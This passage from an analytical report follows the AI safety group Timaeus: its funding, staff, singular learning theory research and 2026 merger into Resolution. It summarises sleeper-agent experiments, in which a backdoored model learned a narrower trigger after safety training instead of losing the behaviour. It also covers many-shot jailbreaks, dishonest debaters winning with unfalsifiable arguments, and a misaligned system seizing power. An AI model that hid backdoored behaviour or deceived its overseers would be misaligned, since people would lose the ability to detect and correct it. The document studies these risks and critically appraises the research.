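| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | Timaeus had asked for $670,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $343,000 | Includes $40,000 paid before the round ended |
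| January 2025 | Good Ventures | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | About $2 million | Manifund's figure |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | Up to $276,000 | $206,000 of it depended on matching donations |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Included the compression study |

The SFF amounts are recommendations, and some may have changed before payment. The estimate for LTFF and AISTOF comes from the 2024 proposal, in which Timaeus said it had secured $800,000 from LTFF, AISTOF, Manifund and SFF. The first Manifund and SFF grants account for about $600,000 of that, which leaves about $200,000 for LTFF and AISTOF.

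Fundraising went more slowly than the founders had hoped. At the launch, Timaeus said it could use another $500,000 immediately and would aim to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. The SFF grant nearly covered the $500,000. But in mid-2024 Timaeus had only enough money to last until 1 January 2025, and the first grants of the larger size came in the month when it would have run out.

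In early 2025, Timaeus reported having about $2.5 million for the year. The Good Ventures grants and the 2024 SFF grant make up $1.9 million of this. The remaining $0.6 million or so is too little to include all of the $2 million from Coefficient Giving, which probably came later or covered a longer period.

On these figures, Open Philanthropy (under both names) and Tallinn supplied about nine tenths of the recorded funding. Timaeus would have struggled to survive if the larger of the two had stopped funding it.

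### Staff and pay

The four people who began the six-month test first looked for junior staff. In August 2023 they advertised several temporary posts in *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability*. One reader thought the offer combined "the worst of both worlds between academia and industry", but acknowledged that the group might still find someone good at that rate of pay.

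By February 2024, Timaeus had three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. It wrote that it was "bottlenecked on senior researchers" who could set directions and lead projects. It also paid well below the usual rates in AI safety. The staff accepted this because they believed in the mission, but Timaeus expected to lose excellent researchers eventually. The low pay also made senior researchers harder to hire, since experienced people usually have better-paid alternatives.

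In its 2024 call for two more research assistants, Timaeus described a team spread across Melbourne, the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Amsterdam. The proposal from that year listed the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people and expected to have up to 12 soon.

The new money let Timaeus advertise four full-time posts in early 2025, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year with five weeks' holiday and health cover. One was for a research lead with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who would design new research directions and train the other researchers. Timaeus also planned to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months and to sponsor visas.

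In January 2026 Timaeus was hiring engineers and scientists on less secure terms than a year earlier. It offered hourly contracts at $50 to $100, based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30 per cent in place of benefits. The posts depended on particular grants lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus would not promise to keep anyone on until it had more funding. It wanted the new staff to scale experiments to models with up to 100 billion parameters.

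By April 2026, shortly before the merger, Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. That month it raised the top of its pay range to $200,000, including a 25 per cent bonus for working at a hub. Without the bonus, the top rate was still $160,000. It was mainly looking for scientists and engineers but would also consider exceptional candidates to lead research.

### How much depended on Melbourne

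Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne supplied much of the senior expertise that Timaeus lacked. Murfet originated the agenda and was the senior author of many of Timaeus's papers. His group also contributed the method for estimating the LLC, and mathematicians who could work out exact results for small networks.

In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus cited four papers as evidence that the agenda had succeeded. They covered the LLC estimator, its test on deep linear networks, the toy network, and the stages in the language model. All four had at least one author from Melbourne, and Murfet and his Melbourne colleague Susan Wei were both authors on three. The toy-network paper and the first version of the estimator paper had no author from Timaeus.

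Those two papers, both from 2023, were also mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched. The Melbourne group would probably have produced the first estimator and the toy-network result without Timaeus and its grants. Timaeus added people who could program and run larger experiments, a software package that outsiders could use, and links to AI safety researchers. Its own staff led the studies of the language model's stages and attention heads.

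Murfet later gave up a tenured post at Melbourne to join Timaeus, which could not promise its new staff a second year of work. By January 2026 he was its director of research, and its research scientists reported to him or, within a project, to that project's lead. His arrival eased the shortage of senior people, but Timaeus now relied on him for its agenda, much of its mathematics and the management of its research.

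The general idea of studying networks as they develop depended less on him. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had doubts about SLT but in 2024 credited Timaeus with helping to popularise the idea. He noted that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the Pythia models, was pursuing its own version.

### Workshops and outside partners

Timaeus used events to look for senior researchers in universities. In September 2023, before the official launch, its founders and collaborators at the University of Amsterdam held a four-day workshop on SLT. A hackathon in Melbourne followed in October. In November, academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan attended a seven-day conference in Oxford, which was followed by a two-day programme introducing senior researchers to long-term open problems in part of the agenda. Three months later Timaeus still named a shortage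 of senior researchers as its bottleneck, though people rarely change fields that quickly.

The Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit in Sydney that advises Australian companies and government on AI policy, offered Timaeus a way to reach policymakers and shared the cost of joint projects. The first project was about how easily further training can undo a model's safety training. The researchers planned to measure this with refined LLCs in open models of about 7 billion parameters and to submit a paper in early 2025. Timaeus listed the project separately from its four new proposals, and Hoogland did not mention it in his later account of those proposals.

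The partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had larger consequences. It began with two projects, which Timaeus expected to finish by April 2025. One, "singular psychometrics", was a study of whether the LLC could distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that can solve the problems, since a high score alone does not show the difference. The other was a search for theoretical limits on how far a model's weights can be compressed.

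Only the second project led to a published study, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The institute supplied money and researchers. People from its Alignment Team later founded Resolution with Timaeus's leaders, so its support for Timaeus was also a step towards the merger.

### What became of the 2024 proposal

In its 2024 Manifund proposal, Timaeus asked for $670,000 over eight months: $100,000 to complete partly funded projects, $410,000 for unfunded ones and $160,000 to speed up the work with two more assistants and extra computing power. Pay accounted for $500,000 of the total and computing for $55,000. Its long-term aim was to produce "understanding-based evals", safety tests that examine how a model arrives at its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

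Donors gave $80,680, about 12 per cent of the request and less than Timaeus had wanted for the partly funded projects alone. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* explained what had happened to the four projects.

| Project | Plan | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | Use refined LLCs to study why safety training can hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it | A position paper, and continuing research on patterning |
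| Backdoor detection | Use data-refined LLCs to find inputs on which a model computes differently | Not built |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Study how a model's method of computation changes over a very long prompt | Not done |
| Understanding-based evaluation | Combine the other projects into a test and try it on models with planted deception or backdoors | An unpublished project, with some ideas reused in the compression study |

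The first project grew out of the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. They had trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger, then tried to train the behaviour away using examples of it. The model instead learned to respond to a more specific trigger. Hubinger's group conjectured that SGD tends to make the simpler change to a network, which may be narrowing the trigger rather than removing the behaviour. Timaeus thought the free energy formula could explain this tendency.

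The conceptual part of this project became *You Are What You Eat*. Hoogland wrote that the applied part continued in *Patterning* and described that work as targeting the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The experiments in *Patterning*, on induction and brackets, were only distantly related to those biases. In its January 2026 job advertisement, Timaeus listed reward models as a near-term application, aiming to make them less likely to reward an answer for its formatting. The connection to the original question about deceptive models was therefore still indirect.

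Hoogland reported that someone else had independently detected backdoors using the Bayesian influence function. That function is closely related to data-refined LLCs, so the result suggests that Timaeus's idea for its backdoor project was reasonable, but it does not show that the detector Timaeus proposed would have worked.

Timaeus planned the jailbreaking project as a sequel to the ridge regression study. A many-shot jailbreak fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. The researchers wanted to know whether the model switches from one way of computing to another as the examples accumulate. Timaeus did not carry out this plan but studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, published in July 2026.

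The evaluation project became singular psychometrics. After the fundraising shortfall, Timaeus prioritised it over the other three and aimed to finish by the end of March 2025, but never published it. Other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, including item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them. Hoogland wrote that this made the project less valuable.

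Donors who gave 12 per cent of the budget could not expect Timaeus to complete all four projects. But the shortfall only partly explains the outcome, since Timaeus secured much more from other funders within months and Hoogland also attributed the changes to shifting research priorities. Some of the changes may have been sensible, as the compression study and patterning were substantial pieces of work. However, the changes also moved effort away from the projects that would have tested most directly whether SLT helps with deception, backdoors and jailbreaks.

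In its early 2025 progress report, Timaeus also set itself the target of demonstrating concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. Its main studies over the following year still used much smaller models.

The close-out report came more than a year after the funded work stopped, and Hoogland apologised for the delay. The report is still useful because it states plainly which projects did not happen.

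### Manifund's "53x" return

Manifund presented its 2023 regrant as a great success. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund wrote that it "could be the single best 2023 AI safety grant" if one judges grants as investors judge startups. The calculation behind this had four steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Resolution received a $160 million grant in 2026, and Manifund credited 20 per cent of it, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
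3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of about 53 times the original money.
4. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 had become worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of Manifund's entire regranting programme up to then.

The 20 per cent share is a judgement. Manifund noted that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower share in case much of the credit belonged to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute. A 50 per cent share would give a return of 133 times, and a 5 per cent share would give 13 times.

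The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumed that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year. In a company, each new sale reduces what earlier investors own. If the share were 20 per cent, sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave the first investors with about half their original stake, and the return would fall from 53 to about 27. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant is conditional. Excluding that amount would lower the return by another third.

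Even a careful version of this calculation would measure fundraising rather than research. The later grant pays for work that Resolution has not yet done, much of it by people who never worked at Timaeus. A funder may give more because earlier results were good, the new plan is attractive, or other funders have shown confidence.

There is evidence that confidence spread in this way. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the public regrant helped Timaeus win money from SFF and others, and Manifund (2025) said that the regrantors' public comments had probably helped. The funders were also connected, as SFF's lists include $564,000 for LTFF, another of Timaeus's backers, in 2023 and $90,000 for Manifund in 2024. An SFF grant also does not mean that its reviewers broadly agreed, because SFF designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one reviewer. Several grants in a row are therefore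 weaker evidence than the same number of independent assessments.

Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, made a more modest case for the regrant in 2025, one much easier to believe than a return of 53 times. He thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, but that the regrant let it start several months sooner and with more security. Hoogland agreed that the money had brought the research forward by months.

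But Richardson also wrote that the agenda's key insight about phase transitions "has been validated", after saying he was not well placed to judge the research. The experiments did not fully support the funder's confidence on this point, and Timaeus itself had switched to speaking of "developmental stages" more than a year before he wrote.

Manifund had a financial interest in presenting its Timaeus grant as a success. When Manifund (2026) appealed for $2 million to $5 million to continue its regranting programme, it put the grant at the top of its list of successes and repeated the figure of $7.6 million. It also asked donors to contribute 5 per cent to its own running costs, or $250,000 on a total of $5 million. Manifund chose the example after seeing which grants had turned out well, so it is weak evidence of how a typical regrant performs.

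## The merger into Resolution in 2026

The $160 million grant in Manifund's calculation went to Sequent, a nonprofit that was about a month old. People from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team had launched it in June 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led Sequent. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he had helped establish training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its reward.

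Resolution's launch post lists seven founders, four of whom came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the Alignment Team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. More researchers from both groups joined them. The launch post's list does not include Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Timaeus's four founders.

About two weeks later the founders changed the name from Sequent to Resolution. They had discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched another startup called Sequent a month before them, working on formal verification (proving mathematically that software is correct). The organisation said the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the theorem that Watanabe used to calculate learning coefficients.

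The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that in the week of 10 July they announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The base alone is more than twenty times Timaeus's total recorded grants. Resolution planned to spend heavily on AI models that help with research and on processors for small and medium experiments, but not on large training runs.

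Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation of the grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains the hurry. Many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and new donors might soon enter the field, so organisations needed time to grow before that money arrived. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, but those groups already had long records, while Resolution's grant was mainly a bet on its people and their plan.

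### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

The founders wanted a principled reason, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect its good behaviour in tests to continue where nobody can test it. They called this higher confidence. They considered the AI companies' methods mostly reactive, because a method that works today may fail later with little warning. A better science of deep learning might provide a principled reason, and so might an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method's risk of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. Their proofs would rely on assumptions about training, since they did not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves. Experiments would then be used to try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

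They knew of no single approach that was highly likely to work, so they planned to pursue many at once and hoped that one or a few successes would be enough. This was a change for Timaeus. It had always left room for other theories, but its leaders now signed a statement that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture".

The launch post's case for a larger organisation started from the claim that no theoretical nonprofit had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and that a small group would struggle to do so within two or three years. That is true of Timaeus, but more engineers would not have solved all its problems, such as the difficulty of sampling in language models.

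Automation was another reason to form a large organisation. Coding agents had improved quickly since late 2025, and AI systems had begun to produce serious mathematics, including a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The founders expected automation to help theory especially, since a proof is easier to check than a vague claim. Using AI on a large scale takes a lot of money and good engineering. It may also take strong security, because AI companies could refuse to share their best models with groups that can't protect them. A large organisation can spread these costs over many projects.

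Finally, the founders thought that ideas from different fields could make up for one another's weaknesses, but only if researchers talked often. If separate groups exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in a few years, they would have time for only a handful of exchanges.

Joining an AI company would have solved the problems of security and access to models. The founders stayed outside because they thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that urgent work would draw them in too. They also wanted to be free to warn the public if alignment turned out to be very hard: "We might need to yell". In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence because it would let the group raise the alarm about dangerous work at the leading companies.

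### Knobs without settings

The founders wrote that SLT "might give us the knobs" but not the settings for them. A knob here is an opportunity to shape what a network becomes, such as a period of training when it is easy to influence or a kind of data that affects it strongly. Timaeus had found small examples of both in its experiments on influence and patterning.

These methods do not show which outcome is better. Wang and Murfet could tell their two bracket rules apart, but with a superintelligent system people might be unable to tell good work from bad, and then they wouldn't know which outcome to aim for.

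The founders hoped to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise systems too capable for people to judge alone. One such method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner.

Debate has its own weakness, which Irving described in an interview with 80,000 Hours at the end of June. In experiments by Beth Barnes at OpenAI, people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. AI systems could fail in the same way if they become better at building arguments than at finding flaws in them. A theory of learning might help by predicting which of these abilities training will produce.

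The founders also wanted learning theory to show whether training can reach a good outcome. A debate may have a safe equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, but this is useless if training never reaches it. This is a sensible role for SLT, but it depends on the weakest part of the theory, because SLT still cannot predict which solutions SGD will reach.

One commenter on the launch post suggested adding research on alignment targets, meaning what a very capable system should try to do. Scalable oversight can help people apply their standards to work they do not fully understand, but someone still has to choose those standards.

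### Areas and directors

Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. To keep the focus and distinct cultures of small teams, it gave a handful of research directors wide freedom over research, hiring and how their teams work. They report to Irving. The launch post described five areas that interested the founders, though they did not promise to build a team for each.

| Area | What it studies |
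|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How AI systems can help people supervise more capable ones |
| Learning theory | How networks learn, using SLT, other theories of deep learning and computational mechanics |
| Heuristic arguments | What models know, and how likely rare behaviours are |
| Game theory | How agents behave under different rules and incentives |
| Personas | How a model's character traits vary together and change during training |

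The work on personas follows up surprising experimental results, such as the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. Irving hoped to learn how such links between traits form, and whether the good ones can survive training up to superintelligence. By the time of the interview, he also listed complexity theory, philosophy and agent foundations as separate areas.

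Resolution has a new team for agent foundations, the attempt to understand reasoning and goal-directed behaviour in general. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of AI agents long before language models. The team's first projects are about the nature of concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory.

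The areas will have to share money and computing power. In an interview, Irving said he did not think Resolution would put everything into the most promising area if superintelligence seemed close, partly because each extra dollar of computing in one area tends to achieve less than the last. He also expected people to disagree about the timing until the very end, and did not want researchers to fear suddenly losing their resources. This gives the SLT researchers some protection if another area becomes more promising, although they now have to compete with other theories for the organisation's attention.

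### Singular learning theory after the launch

By August, Resolution had completed the merger with Timaeus, secured office space and grown to nearly 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Resolution had not published how many staff worked on SLT, but they were probably a minority, since Timaeus had been small.

In July, besides releasing its paper on elicitation, Timaeus was still uploading models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Judging by their names, they included versions of Pythia-1B trained by reinforcement learning to write text with a negative tone. Ji and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Wang and others that applied SLT's tools to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. This fits the plan Timaeus announced in January to study reward models, and it moves the research closer to systems that developers use. In November, *Susceptibilities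 for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* extended one of the tools beyond language.

Irving's best guess is that a combination of personas, scalable oversight and an understanding of how networks learn will work. He would like to build a map of training for a small model, with perhaps 1,000 checkpoints along branching paths, some leading towards good behaviour and others towards bad. Researchers could look for signs that a network was about to branch, and concentrate their efforts there.

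This is close to what Timaeus's founders proposed in 2023, when they hoped to detect transitions and intervene. But any measurement that gave early warning of a branch would do, whether or not it came from SLT, so LLC estimates would have to prove more useful than the alternatives.

### Can theory help in time?

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, which leaves very little time for a basic research programme. In announcing the agent foundations team, Gillen wrote that its work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority.

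Irving also wants AI companies to slow down, and told his interviewer that they should have done so already. But he thinks theory could produce results quickly because so few people have tried it. The missing pieces may be good definitions, which an excellent mathematician might find in six months or a year with the help of AI. He compared the problem to physics, where people can describe a steel beam without a theory of its atoms. A theory of alignment might similarly not need most details of how a network works. He said it "would be very rough" if progress required several decades of very deep mathematics.

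That makes SLT an awkward fit. Its central theorems rest on deep mathematics, and establishing the link to SGD that it still lacks may be just as difficult. Timaeus's record is also a reason for caution, because it missed its own two-year target for concrete alignment techniques, and the closest result, patterning, was limited to very small networks. But Resolution has far more money and much better AI tools than Timaeus had, so it could progress faster.

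A failed attempt could still be valuable. Irving wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes, as complexity theorists do. Some of their best-known results show that whole classes of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous open question. A convincing proof that a popular training method breaks down at high capability could lead companies to change it or governments to slow development. This argument applies best to theory that makes claims about training methods. A negative result about SLT itself, such as evidence that LLC estimates mostly measure curvature, would help researchers choose their tools but would not show that alignment is hard.

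### Trusting automated research

The founders acknowledged that automated research might not work in time, even if the AI systems doing it were not trying to deceive anyone. Machines can prove a clearly stated theorem or run a specified experiment, but someone has to decide which theorem or experiment is worth the effort. Researchers learn this judgement over years, and the founders thought the models of June 2026 had less of it than the best researchers.

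Irving explained why the problem is worse for alignment than for making AI more capable. The developers of AlphaGo once trained a version that looked superhuman when it played against itself, but a human player beat it easily. They noticed, changed something and tried again. Developers eventually discover mistakes that make a model weak, but they might discover a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system only when it seizes power, and then nobody could try again.

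Resolution plans to combine proofs with experiments, so that two different kinds of check can catch a false result. It also plans to have models from different families check one another's work, and to rely on experienced people to choose research directions. The founders did not claim that proofs would be enough, since a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real system.

The remaining errors could be hard to catch in SLT, for example. A computer can verify a theorem about the posterior, but not whether the posterior describes a network trained with SGD. A sampler that stopped too early can also produce a smooth, plausible curve of LLC estimates. An automated system could generate thousands of LLC curves, and people would need to know the method's weaknesses well to spot the bad ones.

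Gillen raised a different concern, that research on automation might make AI systems in general more capable and so leave less time for alignment. Gillen thought Resolution would probably only make better use of existing models, but the team did not want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

### One funder and a small pool of researchers

Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so Resolution depends on one source even more than Timaeus did. Resolution intends to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works. In the launch post, the founders said they were already preparing to seek at least $1 billion, ten times their initial target.

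They expect much of the new philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors could reduce Resolution's dependence on Coefficient Giving. But many would have ties to the companies that Resolution may need to criticise, which could make it harder for Resolution to stay independent.

Growth on this scale also affects smaller groups. The founders admitted that the field was short of experienced researchers and that their hiring might worsen the shortage. They offer pay well above normal nonprofit and university salaries, and part of their grant depends on hiring, which gives them a reason to recruit quickly. At the launch they did not plan to take on people who still needed much mentoring, so Resolution would hire experienced researchers without training many new ones.

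In reply, they promised to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking for results that could be misused. They said they would share their automated research tools with other groups where security allowed, and encourage funders to support smaller organisations. They also said they might eventually give some of their own money to other groups, and the July grant included a small budget for this. Gillen's team has since gone further on training, and plans to hire interns and junior researchers once it has recruited more experienced ones.

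## Should one organisation depend on one mathematical framework?

Resolution's founders planned to pursue many approaches to alignment at once, whereas Timaeus had spent more than two years on one. Timaeus's founders started with SLT and looked for safety problems it might help solve, so nearly everything the organisation produced depended on the same mathematics. That choice should be judged separately from the theory, because a bet can be reckless or sensible whether or not it succeeds.

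Few people have debated the choice directly. Resolution's founders argued for breadth, and some funders have defended focus in general terms. Several other arguments on both sides are reconstructions, and perhaps nobody holds them in quite this form.

### What Timaeus gained from its focus

Work on a single theory can build on earlier results. In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus said it focused on the LLC partly because the coefficient is central to Bayesian statistics, and partly because, in its experience, the LLC often revealed things the loss did not. Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* shows that the LLC and two later tools, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, all come from averages over weights sampled near the trained ones. Susceptibilities cover only small shifts in the data, and Hoogland hoped to extend them to larger ones by adding higher-order terms.

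Timaeus's record supports this argument. A single sampler served all of these tools, so an improvement made for one could help the others. Its researchers also built up practical knowledge. Timaeus told donors that they had to work out again which settings to use at each new scale, and people who do this repeatedly for one method should get better at it. But relying on one sampler also meant that difficulties in sampling language models affected several projects. Researchers can also share a tool without sharing a theory. Vaintrob valued the measurements but doubted that singularities explain them, and could have run the same code.

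A clear programme may also attract mathematicians who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Timaeus took this view at its launch, when it called its subject a "natural bridge" between alignment and the established sciences. Murfet is the best example, since he came to alignment through SLT. Resolution later cited his decision to leave a tenured post as a reason to expect other leading theorists to join. SLT also gave newcomers something to try straight away. In episode *38.2* of AXRP (2024), Hoogland told Filan about a Melbourne hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob, who is one of the theory's better-informed critics. They found that the learning coefficient, SLT's main tool, closely tracked the size of the task a network had to memorise.

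The theory has also reached people outside Timaeus. LOGML's *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, a project description for a summer school on geometry and machine learning, suggests tracking a language model's LLC during different kinds of safety training, then checking whether the LLC curves are related to how easily people can jailbreak the model. Timaeus planned work on jailbreaks in 2024 but did not do it.

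The number of people SLT brought into the field is harder to estimate. The founders predicted in their 2023 Manifund proposal that, if the project succeeded, developmental interpretability would become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of a survey of AI safety agendas, puts the whole area at 10 to 50 full-time staff and names only Hoogland as a representative researcher. Hoogland or Murfet wrote or co-wrote five of the 12 outputs it lists. The others include work on how linguistic representations emerge during pretraining and on what learning dynamics reveal about reasoning. The idea of studying networks as they develop has therefore spread further than the mathematics Timaeus used for it.

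Focusing on one framework can also give a neglected idea a thorough test. Richardson liked the 2023 project partly because almost nobody had applied SLT to alignment and the idea was "big if true". Kosoy thought SLT would clearly be the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers could connect it to SGD and explain what is special about neural networks.

FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* (May 2026) makes the general case for focus using the example of Warren Weaver, who directed science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver chose a few fields and tried to give them everything they needed. The comparison with Timaeus is loose, because a field contains many laboratories with different ideas, and Weaver spent twenty years building up molecular biology. Using a famous success as the example also leaves out the funders whose concentrated bets failed.

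Timaeus tested its measurements thoroughly but did not finish testing whether they were useful. It showed that the LLC estimator can run on large models and found that structure often forms in slow stages, not in the sudden transitions the founders had expected. A group that gave SLT only a few months might have stopped before learning either. But Timaeus never finished the projects that would have tested its tools on backdoors and deception, and it did not close the gaps that Kosoy had pointed out.

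The last argument for concentration is that the funder can diversify instead. A funder with twenty grantees can tolerate most of them failing, so each grantee can commit to one idea. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes giving as "hits-based" and puts Timaeus first among its hits. The 2023 grants to Timaeus were less than 3 per cent of the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting by 2026, so it could have lost them all without much harm to the programme.

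*Why I funded PIBBSS* describes a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which in the donor's view mainly supports basic research. The donor thought a field with about half basic and half applied work would be a better overall strategy, but was still willing to fund an organisation that leaned towards one side. Larger funders also support more than one approach. Open Philanthropy lists $1.65 million for research at the University of Texas at Austin on AI safety and computational complexity theory, slightly more than Good Ventures gave Timaeus in January 2025.

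This arrangement protects funders more than grantees, because Timaeus got most of its money from two sources and its staff could not divide their careers among twenty organisations. The arrangement also works only if funders can tell when an idea has failed, and neither Richardson nor Gleave felt able to judge Timaeus's approach.

### What Timaeus risked

The obvious danger of depending on one framework is that all of the work could fail together, which is the main reason Resolution's founders wanted a portfolio. In early 2025, Timaeus also said it had diversified its research, so that some of it could be useful whether advanced AI came soon or late. But its near-term work on memorised tests and compression and its longer-term work on choosing training data all relied on SLT.

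The best reply is that the tools can be useful even if the theory behind them fails. The Bayesian influence function, for example, would still have worked on image classifiers even if Watanabe's formula never applied to a network of realistic size. In practice, the sampler may have been a greater shared risk than the theorems, because all these tools depend on it.

Another worry, reconstructed here, is that people whose careers depend on a theory have reasons to read results favourably. Without being dishonest, they may be slower to doubt an encouraging result than a discouraging one. Timaeus hired people specifically for "applications of singular learning theory", in the words of its 2025 advertisement, and its grants paid for the same thing. It also twice assessed its own central idea while seeking money or staff. In 2024, it wrote of its attempt to establish that developmental interpretability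 was viable, "This succeeded." A few months later, it named the validation of SLT as one of its three major research successes of the year.

However, Timaeus made admissions that did not help its case. It stopped calling its main results phase transitions, Murfet publicly conceded a good deal to Skalse, and Hoogland told donors which projects had not happened. Breadth doesn't remove the motive either. Resolution intends to raise larger sums once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research, so its staff have a reason to see success there. One advantage of a broad organisation may be that colleagues in competing areas have a reason to check each other's results. Outsiders can also check results, but the comparison by Ji and colleagues with a known circuit in a pretrained language model did not appear until three years after Timaeus's launch.

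A narrow organisation can also depend on a few experts, as Timaeus did on Murfet. In 2023 the founders told donors that the agenda would not exist without them, which a donor could have taken as a warning. One possible reply, again a reconstruction, is that breadth can make the problem worse. If 40 researchers cover eight areas, each area has only five people, and losing one director could end the work in that area. Specialists in the same subject can more easily take over each other's work. Timaeus got some of this benefit because several people led its papers, but its overall direction still depended on Murfet.

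SLT might also be correct but do nothing for safety. Timaeus acknowledged in early 2025 that its scientific results did not yet establish that the theory would make a positive difference to safety. Relying on one theory adds to this risk if the theory determines which problems people work on. The first reason Timaeus gave for choosing its 2024 projects was that they suited the comparative advantages of its agenda. An organisation set up to detect backdoors, by contrast, could have tried any method and kept the one that worked best.

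Specialists can answer that they should work where they have an advantage, provided that the problem matters. The 2024 projects met that condition. They concerned hidden behaviours that survive safety training, and Timaeus also chose them to prepare for what alignment researchers call a sharp left turn. In that scenario, a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. The weakness was that Timaeus then put most of its effort into other work.

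Finally, basic science may take too long, a worry that Gillen shares. Hoogland tells the history of the steam engine in support of theory, but it also illustrates this problem. In 1817 a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee responded by recommending safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron in place of cast iron. By Hoogland's account, the deeper theory took at least another two decades, and in the meantime passengers had to rely on the practical measures.

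*Why I funded PIBBSS* gives the best reply, which is that basic research could be critical if there is more time than expected. Like insurance, such research can be worthwhile even if it isn't useful in the most likely case. Short timelines also count against slow theory in general, not just against relying on one framework. An organisation with ten slow theories is hardly safer than one with a single slow theory, so breadth helps only if some of the approaches can produce results quickly.

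### An invented example

Suppose ten separate groups each pursue a different approach to alignment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a single organisation pursued all ten instead, working on so many might distract its staff and halve each chance, or shared ideas might raise each chance by half. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently.

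| Arrangement | Chance for each approach | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate groups | 10% | 65% |
| One organisation, where breadth halves each chance | 5% | 40% |
| One organisation, where shared ideas help | 15% | 80% |

The chance that all ten separate groups fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. All three arrangements try the same ten approaches, so diversification itself does not distinguish them. The dispute is over whether bringing people together helps the work on each approach more than it distracts from it.

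Resolution's founders gave their research directors so much freedom because they took this drawback seriously. Gillen's team wants to stay curious about basic questions, because people can otherwise drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. A large organisation in a hurry could easily encourage that drift.

The expected benefit is that a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, researchers working on heuristic arguments have produced conjectures that Resolution thinks people from other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle. A team that discovers a flaw in an automated research tool can also warn the others. The founders' main example was their own collaboration before the merger, which led to the compression study. One study doesn't show how often such exchanges would help or what resources they would require.

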